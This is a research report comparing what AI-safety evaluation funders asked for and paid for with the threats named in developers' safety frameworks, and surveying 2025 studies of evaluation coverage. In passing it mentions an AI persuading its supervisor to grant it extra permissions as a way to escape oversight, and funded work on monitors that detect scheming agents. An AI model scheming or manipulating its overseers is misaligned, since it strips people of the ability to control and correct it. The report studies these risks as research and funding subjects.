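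Anthropic's safety-level list included social manipulation. The company warned applicants that they would need a theory of how a model makes disinformation worse than it already is, and a way to isolate the model's contribution. Coefficient Giving mentioned persuasion only as a way for AI to escape oversight. A test of whether a chatbot can persuade its supervisor to grant it extra permissions would fit that call, but a test of whether it can change votes would need a separate threat model.

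The British institute (AISI) covered the widest range of social topics. For its systemic grants, it suggested misinformation, the labour market, critical infrastructure and the infrastructure that AI agents will need. It also asked what could go wrong when education, healthcare and finance come to depend on AI, and what agents might do when they interact "in the wild". Two years later, Google DeepMind and its partners devoted a whole funding call to that last question.

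The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice named after the law it serves, includes one contract for harmful manipulation and another for "sociotechnical risks". The notice doesn't define sociotechnical risks, but the term usually refers to harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, which might include bias or the loss of professional skills. For each risk, contractors would hold workshops to describe how the harm comes about, set thresholds and build tests that the Commission keeps private. Developers use the same method of risk models and thresholds for weapons, and the tender applies it to a broad social category.

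A funder may leave a harm out of a call by oversight, and most funders said they would consider other ideas. An explicit exclusion is better evidence of what a funder would refuse. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ruled out benchmarks of fairness, ethics, alignment and whether agents refuse harmful requests. It wanted to know how competent agents are when they do not refuse, so the exclusion was not aimed at social harms in particular. It invited studies of real-world effects in a companion call, which paid out less than a tenth as much. That difference is hard to interpret without knowing how many good proposals each call received or how much money the projects needed.

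The multi-agent call, as reproduced in Granted's *Investing in Multi-Agent AI Safety Research* (2026), excludes research on the safety of single agents and on inequality in who can deploy powerful agents. The partners accepted that this inequality is related to their subject but considered it a separate research agenda. A team wanting to study whether rich firms' agents routinely get better deals than poor people's agents would therefore have needed other funding.

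### Two measures of overlap

To compare funders' requests with developers' frameworks numerically, this report uses five categories that cover most of the threats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have named since 2023: CBRN weapons, cyber-attack, automated AI research, other loss of control, and manipulation. Manipulation has the weakest claim to be on the list, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025 and Anthropic's current policy does not emphasise it.

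The *match* is the share of a call's harm categories that the frameworks also name. The *reach* is the share of the five framework categories that the call covers. A call that asked only about cyber-attack would have a match of 100% and a reach of 20%. In the table below, "partly" means that the threat appears only as an example, as one aspect of something else, or under a similar heading that addresses a different concern.

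| Call | Funder type | Sum offered | CBRN | Cyber-attack | Automated AI research | Other loss of control | Manipulation | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, November 2023 | Philanthropy | $0.3–3M per grant; $25M granted | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Replacement of workers |
| AISI systemic grants, May 2024 | Government | Up to £8.5M | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Labour market; failures in key sectors; interacting agents |
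| Anthropic, July 2024 | Developer | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other national security risks; societal impacts |
| AI Safety Fund, three calls, November–December 2024 | Industry and philanthropy | $350–600K per project; up to $500K for agents | Biology only | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Impersonated agents; forged media |
| Coefficient Giving, early 2025 | Philanthropy | $200K–5M per grant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | None |
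| UK government Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Government | £5M | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Failures of critical systems |
| European Commission tender, 2025 | Government | €9.08M | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Sociotechnical risks |
| Google DeepMind and partners, June 2026 | Developer, philanthropy and government | Up to $10M | No | No | No | Yes | No | Collusion, conflict, instability, attacks on agents |
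| DARPA and NSF, June 2026 | Government | $750K–3M per project | No | No | No | Yes | No | Failures and leaks in military use |

Most lines in the Challenge Fund and AI Forge calls describe remedies, so these two calls can't be scored meaningfully. For the other calls, the lower figure in a range counts only clear cases, and the higher figure also includes partial ones.

| Call | Match | Reach |
|---|---|---|
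| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 2 of 3 | 2–4 of 5 |
| AISI systemic grants | 0–2 of 5 | 0–2 of 5 |
| Anthropic | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| AI Safety Fund, three calls together | 3–4 of 5 | 3–4 of 5 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 4 of 4 | 3–4 of 5 |
| European Commission | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Google DeepMind and partners | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Anthropic's call covers every framework threat but has a lower match score than Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, because Anthropic also asked about other things. Every capability on Coefficient Giving's list belongs to a framework category, but the list omits CBRN weapons, perhaps the best known category. The two lowest-scoring calls come from a government and from a group that includes a leading developer, so the type of funder alone doesn't predict the score.

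These figures count lines in a document and don't measure how much money will follow. They also cover only the parts of a call that name harms. Two of the three areas in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call were the science of evaluation and better access to models for outside evaluators. In the first, it would consider work on capabilities with no direct link to a catastrophe, provided the methods could carry over to dangerous capabilities. This call had a perfect match score, but a team could have won money from it without testing for any of the developers' threats.

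### How the size of a category changes the score

Anthropic's call has the longest list of harms, with seven headings, so it shows most clearly how much the match depends on who counts. Six headings are on the safety-level list: cybersecurity, CBRN, autonomy, other national security risks, manipulation and misalignment. The seventh is societal impacts. Five of the seven (71%) also appear in the frameworks, all except other national security risks and societal impacts.

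But the heading "societal impacts" covers eight separate harms, from discrimination to homogenisation. If each harm counts as its own category and the other headings stay whole, the call has 14 categories. The frameworks still name five of them, or 36%.

That is unfair in the other direction, since it splits only the social harms. CBRN can also be split into four kinds of weapon, cybersecurity into three steps in an attack, autonomy into the three abilities that Anthropic listed, and manipulation into disinformation and manipulation proper. Including misalignment, the frameworks then name 13 of the 22 categories, or 59%.

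| Way of counting | Named in frameworks | Total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks: the safety-level list and societal impacts | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Anthropic's seven headings | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Seven headings, with societal impacts split into eight | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| All headings split where the call allows it | 13 | 22 | 59% |

The text of the call is the same in each of these rows. At 36%, Anthropic's call would appear slightly less similar to the frameworks than the British systemic grants do on their most generous count, 40%. That can't be right, because Anthropic built half its call around its own framework, while the British institute set out to study something else.

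Reach also depends on how the categories are counted. The AI Safety Fund's three calls clearly cover three of the five framework categories, or 60%. If CBRN is split into four categories, the fund covers only the biological one, and its reach falls to three of eight, or 38%. It is reasonable to argue that the five-category count is fairer because developers also concentrate on biology, as OpenAI does, but that argument depends on a judgment about which threats matter, which no formula can settle.

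How well a call matches a developer's list of threats also depends on which version of the framework is used. Anthropic's 2024 call had a prominent line on cyber-attack, which the company's July 2026 policy doesn't emphasise, so the call would match that policy less closely than it matched the company's list when the call was written. A percentage for any of these calls therefore means little without the categories and framework version used to calculate it. Under every method of counting, Anthropic asked about all five framework threats, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving listed no capability from outside them.

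### How the calls changed over time

Two funders moved closer to the developers' frameworks from one call to the next. In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked whether agents could replace people in professions that employ much of the workforce. In 2025, it asked for benchmarks tied to global catastrophic risk and no longer listed large-scale job replacement. The share of its listed items that matched the frameworks rose from 2 of 3 to 4 of 4, but the lists are so short that removing one item accounts for the whole change.

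Britain's 2024 systemic grants invited work on jobs, schools and hospitals. The 2025 Challenge Fund replaced these with misuse, control and alignment, and kept resilience as a fourth priority. AISI then offered up to £1 million for research on alignment alone through *The Alignment Project*, and does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026. The shift coincided with AISI's change of name and what the government called its "renewed security focus". A change in ministers' priorities would explain the shift even if developers' frameworks had no influence. The Challenge Fund's official listing also welcomed proposals on other topics, so the shift was less complete than the fund's four priorities suggest.

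In their June 2026 calls, funders moved away from the developers' list of threats, towards groups of agents and military reliability. Neither subject is its own category in the Anthropic or OpenAI frameworks. Through the end of 2025, funders appeared to be moving towards the developers' list, but that trend is much less clear when the 2026 calls are included.

### Where the lists came from

Anthropic explicitly asked for evaluations that would measure the safety levels in its own policy. For other funders, the evidence is citations, which are easy to overinterpret.

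Open Philanthropy's 2023 call is the clearest case of an outside funder borrowing from a developer's framework. It appeared two months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and listed the evaluations in that policy, along with a set of tasks from METR, as examples of eligible projects. It also quoted the policy to set part of its standard of difficulty. The hardest tasks had to be at least as consequential as Anthropic's, each of which would take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. The call gave other reasons for its list of threats, chiefly that experts disagree about how soon agents could transform the economy or cause a disaster.

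A note to the call also shows a personal connection between funders and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began.

Coefficient Giving identified its sources more explicitly in the 2025 call. A footnote credits *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder when it was called Open Philanthropy. For "other views", the footnote points to an essay on the British institute's early evaluations, a statement from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing, and *Common Elements*, METR's comparison of developers' frameworks.

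This proves that the drafters used Karnofsky's list and knew where to find a summary of the frameworks, but not that they took their threats from the frameworks. Writers who offer a document as another view usually imply that their own list came from somewhere else. The drafters' list also has no CBRN line, and someone copying from METR's comparison would be unlikely to leave out biological weapons.

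Frameworks could still have influenced the call indirectly. Karnofsky may have read them before ranking his tripwires, and the drafters could then have picked up the frameworks' threats from his essay. The footnote doesn't rule that out, nor does it show whether the drafters would have chosen the same capabilities without him. Early drafts of the call might show this. If cyber-attack was already on the list before anyone consulted the essay, for example, the drafters would have cited it because it agreed with their choice, not because it influenced them.

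Open Philanthropy's stated purpose also suggests that it was not simply supplying developers with tests. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called laboratories' safety frameworks "safety-washing", the person who had posted the funder's call replied that laboratories were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not decide releases in the long term. The same person added that such evaluations already feed into developers' scaling policies. The benchmarks could therefore meet developers' needs even if the funder wanted them for governments.

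An industry body helped decide which models qualified under the AI Safety Fund's November calls. The calls required projects to focus on "frontier AI models" and linked the phrase to the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. For the threats themselves, the biosecurity call listed nine works as relevant literature. Two carried the name of a developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, and none was a safety framework. One of the others recommended risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools.

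The law is the obvious common source for the European tender and developers' frameworks. The tender's first four subjects are the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice prioritizes, and the European Commission wants the tests to enforce the AI Act. The tender would resemble developers' frameworks even if nobody at the Commission had read one, though developers' earlier choices may have influenced the Code.

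In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to work on interpretability, control and robustness, which became the subjects of AI Forge. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on the particular challenges. The companies could therefore influence the details, but the three subjects were already fixed. DARPA says industry neglects these challenges because they offer no quick commercial return. It openly aims to change which problems developers focus on, and hopes to persuade the companies to invest in these.

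The multi-agent call grew out of its funders' own papers. Schmidt Sciences credits three, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's paper supplied the call's main list of failures, including collusion, conflict and destabilising dynamics. Google DeepMind had named the danger of interacting agents in its research before it offered money to study it, but its September 2025 framework had no threshold for groups of agents and so did not commit the company to act if researchers found that danger.

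## Which evaluation projects were paid for

The projects funders choose can differ from the ones they invite. The AI Safety Fund spent a little over $5.2 million on its second round of grants, and the British government spent up to £4 million on its systemic safety grants, or about $5.3 million at $1.33 to the pound. Both funders published the title of every project, so their choices can be compared closely. The two sets of projects have very little in common.

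The projects below fall into five groups: biology, cyber, agents and scheming, multi-agent systems, and other. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each project is grouped by the harm named in its title, so a project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents counts as cyber. If the title names no harm, the project is grouped by the grantee's usual field, and its placement is doubtful.

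A project counts as an evaluation if, according to its title or description, it will test AI models or their effects on users. A tool for monitoring bad behaviour does not count, although an evaluator might later use it.

### The AI Safety Fund

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, which began in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the round's themes as biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour. All three fit easily within developers' frameworks.

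Two of the early projects produced biology benchmarks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it now. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and arranged them by the steps of an attack, so that testers can see where a model's help would matter most. At the end of 2025, these prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

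The Forum also announced in June 2025 that it was paying for an uplift study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The Forum did not state the cost, so the totals below exclude this study.

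The AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals in its second round. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the chosen projects by title.

| Grantee | Subject | Group | Evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats that mimic proteins | Biology | No, a detection tool |
| Faculty AI | Automated attempts to draw dangerous biological help from models | Biology | Yes |
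| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Biology (doubtful) | Yes |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Biology (doubtful) | Yes |
| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cyber | Yes |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS" | Cyber (doubtful) | Yes |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cyber | Yes |
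| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming in agents | Agents and scheming | No, a monitoring tool |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Multi-agent systems | No, an oversight method |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Multi-agent systems | Doubtful |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their adversaries | Other | Yes |

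The SecureBio and FutureHouse titles don't mention biology, but SecureBio works on biosecurity and FutureHouse builds AI for biological research. In the Nemesys title, "ICS" probably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, though Nemesys's earlier grant was for work on bacteria. The Morgan State project is about cybersecurity, but its title doesn't show whether the participants will attack networks or defend them. If they defend them, we will learn more about a benefit of AI than about a danger.

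Under this rule, seven of the 11 projects concern biology or cyber, slightly fewer than the eight to ten the fund had planned to support. If FutureHouse and SecureBio belong in other categories, the number falls to five.

The Forum did not publish how much each project received, but the calls set limits of $600,000 for biology and cyber projects and $500,000 for agent projects. If the fund kept to those limits, the four projects outside biology and cyber received at most $2.1 million together, allowing $600,000 for FAR.AI in case it applied under the cyber call. The seven biology and cyber projects would then have received between $3.1 million and $4.2 million, or about 60% to 81% of the round.

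Moving the two biology projects with unclear titles to other groups lowers the range to 37–58%. Their classification therefore creates about as much uncertainty as all the missing sums.

In its calls, the fund asked for ways to test watermarks on AI-generated media, the topic furthest from developers' frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum also lists synthetic content among the risks that the second round addresses. But none of the 11 titles mentions watermarks, images or video. The fund may have received few good proposals on the subject, or one of the projects may cover it without mentioning it in the title.

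However, the fund paid for two projects on groups of agents, which have no category of their own in the Anthropic or OpenAI frameworks. This industry fund was therefore willing to pay for work outside its donors' published lists.

### The British systemic safety grants

None of the 20 projects that the UK AI Security Institute funded is about biological weapons or hacking with AI. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist and an expert panel assessed it, but the institute made the final selection, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

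One project, at Oxford, belongs under agents and scheming because it concerns the safety of agents that operate computers. Three others study how agents interact: one at King's College London covers interaction in general, one at Edinburgh covers games, and one at Leeds covers telecoms.

Of the other 16, five deal with AI in clinics, courts, investment, hazardous industries and the development of self-driving vehicles. Three are about work, including one on workplaces and one on AI in the public sector. Two address misinformation and two address privacy. The remaining four include one on developing ways to investigate AI incidents, one on keeping data confidential while a model processes it, and one on how AI should make hard choices.

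The title of the last project, BRA(AI)N, mentions resilience and accountability in "Artificial Intelligence Navigation", which leaves the project's subject unclear. It may be the education project, since the UK AI Security Institute says that the grants cover education and no title mentions schools or teaching.

Only three of the 20 projects are clearly evaluations. Two, the Oxford project on computer-operating agents and the King's College London project on cooperation, include the word in their titles. The third, led from Southampton, assesses how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, which could expose someone's location. Three more might qualify: the Edinburgh and Leeds projects on interacting agents, and one on the oversight of language models in clinics. The rest appear to be studies of people and institutions, or tools for making AI safer.

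The institute also says it funded research on how automation affects operators' skills. As with the doctors' fading skills, measuring that loss requires studying people at work, and testing the model alone would reveal very little.

The British projects could receive at most £200,000 each, so the three clear evaluations cost at most £600,000, or about $800,000. The seven clear evaluations in the AI Safety Fund's second round cost at least $3.1 million, calculated as before. The two rounds were almost the same size, but the industry fund spent roughly four times as much on evaluations, or twice as much if all three doubtful British projects count as evaluations.

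Counting only evaluations, rather than all the research, makes the awards look more similar to the threats listed in developers' frameworks. Of the 31 projects in the two rounds, nine (29%) are about biology, cyber, or agents and scheming, the three groups closest to the frameworks. Of the ten clear evaluations, seven (70%) are in those groups. Including the four doubtful evaluations lowers the share to seven of 14, or half.

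Only the photo-location project clearly evaluates a harm to ordinary people in their daily lives. One project is very few for a scheme that covered courts, clinics and workplaces. However, these funders may not be typical, and universities test for such harms with other money.

Neither funder has published its rejected proposals, so we can't tell how much of this pattern comes from the funders and how much from the applicants. If 65 of the AI Safety Fund's 100 or so proposals were about biology or cyber, the fund would have funded about seven such projects out of 11 even with no preference between topics. If only 30 were, it must have favoured them heavily. Both funders had plenty of room to choose, since the AI Safety Fund accepted fewer than 11% of proposals and the British scheme fewer than 7%.

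### How the sums compare

The British government helped to fund the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That is nearly seven times the maximum cost of the systemic grants. Other governments, philanthropies and companies contributed, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

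Less is known about the institute's Challenge Fund. It offered £5 million in grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* and UKAuthority, which would pay for 25 to 100 projects. The government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), lists August 2025 as the closing date for applications. These figures don't show how much the institute awarded or for what.

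The systemic grants programme was also supposed to be larger. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the government had earmarked £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase and the rest for later ones. There is little sign that a second phase took place. Werner's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024) said in a September 2025 update that the government had confirmed another £4 million to £4.5 million that July, but cited no official announcement. A later description of the institute's grants, which the directory Granted AI reproduces, mentions only "the first 20 projects" and says applications are closed. More than half of the promised money may therefore never have reached researchers.

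It is also unclear what the 20 projects have produced. The institute expected results within 12 months. Werner says early findings influenced one of the institute's publications, but again cites no source.

Canada has a smaller programme. In 2025, its AI Safety Institute gave $2.4 million (presumably Canadian dollars) to 12 projects through the research organisation CIFAR, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). That is about $200,000 per project, less than half the average in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

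Open Philanthropy spent more on evaluation than any of these funders is known to have. Its 2023 call for agent benchmarks led to $25 million in grants, almost three times the total from the AI Safety Fund's two rounds.

In the table, sums in brackets are estimates based on equal awards to every project in a round, except for the British systemic grants, where they are based on the maximum award. A dash means the published summaries don't give enough detail to sort the awards.

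| Funder type | Scheme | Money | Projects | Biology | Cyber | Agents and scheming | Multi-agent systems | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and philanthropy | AI Safety Fund, first round | $4M | 12 | At least 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Industry and philanthropy | AI Safety Fund, second round | $5.2M | 11 | 4 ($1.9M) | 3 ($1.4M) | 1 ($0.5M) | 2 ($0.9M) | 1 ($0.5M) |
| Government | British systemic grants | Up to £4M | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 (£0.2M) | 3 (£0.6M) | 16 (£3.2M) |
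| Government | British Challenge Fund | £5M offered | Not stated | – | – | – | – | – |
| Government | Canadian programme | $2.4M | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Government, industry and philanthropy | Alignment Project, first round | Over £27M | Over 60 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks | $25M | Not stated | At least 1 | At least 1 | – | – | – |

The largest sums are also the hardest to classify. Open Philanthropy's call covered benchmarks of office work and software engineering as well as biology and hacking. Biology and hacking would dominate the evaluation money in this table if they received most of the call's $25 million, but might not if most of it went to the other two topics.

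Individual grants can fund quite different work. Open Philanthropy recommended $622,167 for a team at Oxford to build a benchmark that tests whether language models can reproduce results from papers in computational science and engineering. This is relevant to automated research, but it is not a weapons test.

Adding up projects can also count one test twice when two types of funder support work on it. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts does on the virology test that the AI Safety Fund had supported (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025).

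### The benchmarks that governments used before release

According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American AI safety institutes used two of the benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes were using both benchmarks by early 2025, little more than a year after the call opened. Cybench consists of multi-step hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. LAB-Bench's tasks include designing experimental protocols and interpreting figures.

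This is good evidence that governments wanted tests for hacking and biology. It also suggests that an outside team can build something useful without a contract from a developer or a government. An evaluator choosing a topic could reasonably expect work on hacking or biology to be used.

The institutes' use of these two benchmarks is much weaker evidence that governments did not want other tests. The institutes could only use benchmarks that existed, and Open Philanthropy had paid for these two. They might have used a good benchmark of manipulation just as readily if offered one. Showing that demand was narrow would require cases in which the institutes turned down well-made tests of other harms. Coefficient Giving also chose these examples to show that its earlier call had worked. It says that testers have used other tasks privately, but it does not say how many of the benchmarks it funded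 went unused.

The institutes also used the two benchmarks despite serious limitations. Cybench measures a precursor to catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws in software. On LAB-Bench, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human performance in two of five categories. A high score on either benchmark therefore couldn't show that a model was dangerous. The institutes may have chosen these benchmarks as much because nothing better was ready as because they preferred these topics.

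Coefficient Giving responded by asking for harder benchmarks, including ones that cover a whole cyber-attack. This gives established topics an advantage that has little to do with how dangerous they are. When models become too capable for a benchmark that governments already use, a funder has an obvious reason to pay for a replacement, but that reason doesn't apply to harms that have never had a benchmark.

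## Surveys of what is evaluated and what is not

Two surveys from 2025 counted different things, so their results on which harms have tests seem to contradict each other. In one, most developers release models without reporting any test for bias. In the other, bias is one of the best covered subjects, and the threats in developers' safety frameworks have almost no tests. Both sets of numbers are roughly right, but both surveys left out the specialist tests that the new funders pay for.

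### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected the reports that developers published with 186 models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact. A report scored 0 if it included no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if readers could understand or repeat the test. Reports could also earn partial credit on energy and cost by naming the hardware used.

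The researchers then looked for evaluations published after release and found 248 sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, developers wrote 17, and the other 20 were by developers who tested their own models alongside other companies'. When two annotators independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time, so the scores are fairly consistent. But the scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a bad test could score 3, and a good one that the company kept private would score 0.

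Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The table shows how many release reports scored above zero on each dimension and how many results from outsiders the researchers found. Each result is one model's score on one dimension.

| Dimension | Release reports with any evaluation | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 of 186 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 of 186 (50%) | 1,388 |
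| Unequal performance across groups | 65 of 186 (35%) | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 77 of 186 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 of 186 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 86 of 186 (46%) | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 of 186 (8.06%) | 0 |

Moderation labour, meaning the working conditions of the people who label training data and screen disturbing material, is the clearest case of neglect in the survey. Outsiders can test a chatbot for stereotypes by typing questions into it, but they can't find out what a contractor pays its labellers unless someone tells them. A grant for more outside evaluators would do little about this neglect unless developers also disclosed more.

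Which gaps appear in the survey depends on the list of harms that Reuel and colleagues chose. They rejected an earlier mapping by Weidinger and colleagues (2023) as too narrow because it covered only how models behave. But their own list leaves out effects that depend on how people use a model, including effects on trust, inequality and jobs. A lack of evaluations for doctors' fading skills would therefore not appear as a gap.

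### The decline in reporting, and a partial recovery

Developers' reporting has become less detailed over time, especially on bias and the environment. Averaging the quarterly scores by year, weighted by the number of models, gives this picture:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Energy and emissions | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
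| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Some of this decline could reflect a changing mix of companies, since a developer that never reported anything would lower the average as soon as it began releasing models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive releases from the same developers. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

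In the third quarter of 2025, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and privacy from zero to 0.64, while energy and emissions fell again, from 0.27 to 0.18. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so one report scoring 3 instead of 0 on bias would have raised that average by 0.27. The data end there, and the recovery may not have lasted.

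The survey doesn't show whether safety frameworks contributed to the decline. Companies published the frameworks over the same years, and staff who once tested for bias may have moved to testing for bioweapons, but the researchers did not score reports on bioweapons or any other threat named in the frameworks. Energy reporting had also lost most of its detail by the middle of 2023, before Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September.

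### Why outsiders scored so much higher

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly results from how the researchers found the reports. They included a developer's report because a model had been released, then scored it on all seven dimensions, giving a zero for each one it didn't address. They found outsiders' papers by searching for each dimension with phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on bias". A paper found that way almost always contains an evaluation of bias, so it almost never scores zero on bias, and the researchers didn't give it zeros for leaving out other dimensions, such as carbon emissions.

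Suppose a university team publishes an excellent paper on bias and nothing else. The paper contributes a score of 3. If the team were scored as developers were, with zeros for the six dimensions it did not set out to test, it would average 0.43. That is lower than the developers' average, but it would not show that the team did worse work.

Developers' own reports show the same effect. The 186 release reports average only about 0.56, but the published figure of 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers released later. The researchers found these later evaluations in much the same way as outsiders' papers, and the totals imply that they averaged about 2. Some of the difference is probably real, since the researchers observed that developers' later reports tend to be more thorough, but much of it must come from how the researchers collected the reports.

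The researchers' regression, which controls for country, type of organisation and year, shows a large gap between developers and outsiders on six dimensions. It can't correct for papers that never entered the data because they had nothing to report. The data include no outside results for comparison on the seventh dimension, moderation labour.

The 2.64 does show that outsiders who evaluate a harm usually explain what they did, but the number of outside results is better evidence of whether harms are neglected. The more than 1,300 results on sensitive content and 465 on bias show that at least some harms missing from the frameworks have evaluators. Reuel and colleagues did not record who paid for this work, so the funders who issued calls for evaluations may have paid for none of it.

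Outside evaluators also focus on popular models. American models received the most attention, followed by Chinese ones. There can therefore be hundreds of evaluation results for a harm even though many smaller developers' models have never been tested for it.

### What people inside the field said about priorities

The researchers interviewed ten people to find out why reporting was uneven. One interviewee at a company said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because the subject had become touchy. Companies had more reason to report on sensitive content, because business customers worry that a chatbot will embarrass them by saying something offensive. An academic said toxicity already fits into companies' ordinary risk management, while bias and unequal performance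 matter less to their reputations.

The first interviewee also said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". On this account, companies test for a harm when someone inside the company needs the results. They need results on a few threats for their safety frameworks and on offensive content for worried customers, but nobody creates a need for results on labellers' pay.

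Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that most of the seven dimensions had no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. Another, at a nonprofit, lacked the staff. Energy is hard to report partly because some computing providers won't tell developers where their data centres are, and emissions from the same electricity use vary by location. New funding could help with methods and staff, but it wouldn't make companies publish embarrassing figures.

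Ten interviews are thin evidence, and the sample was not neutral. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and those people's contacts, and seven of the ten interviewees worked in the United States. Although the paper describes the interviewees as representing developers, two were academics and one worked for a civil society organisation. The interviewers were instructed to show the charts before asking why the trends were occurring, which invites explanations even from people who had never noticed the trends. The remarks are most useful as accounts of how particular companies set priorities.

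### Counting exam questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bench-2-CoP* whether the benchmarks that leading developers cite would help them comply with the EU's Code of Practice. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, then chose six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, supplied another 30%. The rest came from two tests of reasoning and common sense, TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. No company in the review had cited Humanity's Last Exam, but the researchers included it to see whether a newer benchmark did better.

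The researchers took 22 categories from the Code, 13 of them capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with the categories it tested. Human experts had labelled 597 of the questions, and the model's labels matched theirs fairly well.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

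The researchers then worked out which categories contribute to each of the Code's four priority risks, and added up the questions.

| Risk | Questions credited | Share of all questions | Questions directly on the threat | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | Hallucination (104,640) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
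| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | At most 31 | Misalignment (813) |

The figure for manipulation is the least believable. Factual questions in MMLU count as tests of hallucination because a model can pick the wrong answer, and hallucination counts towards manipulation. Someone trying to swing an election might well exploit a model that invents facts, but getting a chemistry question wrong isn't manipulation, and a model could be extremely persuasive without making any such mistakes. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

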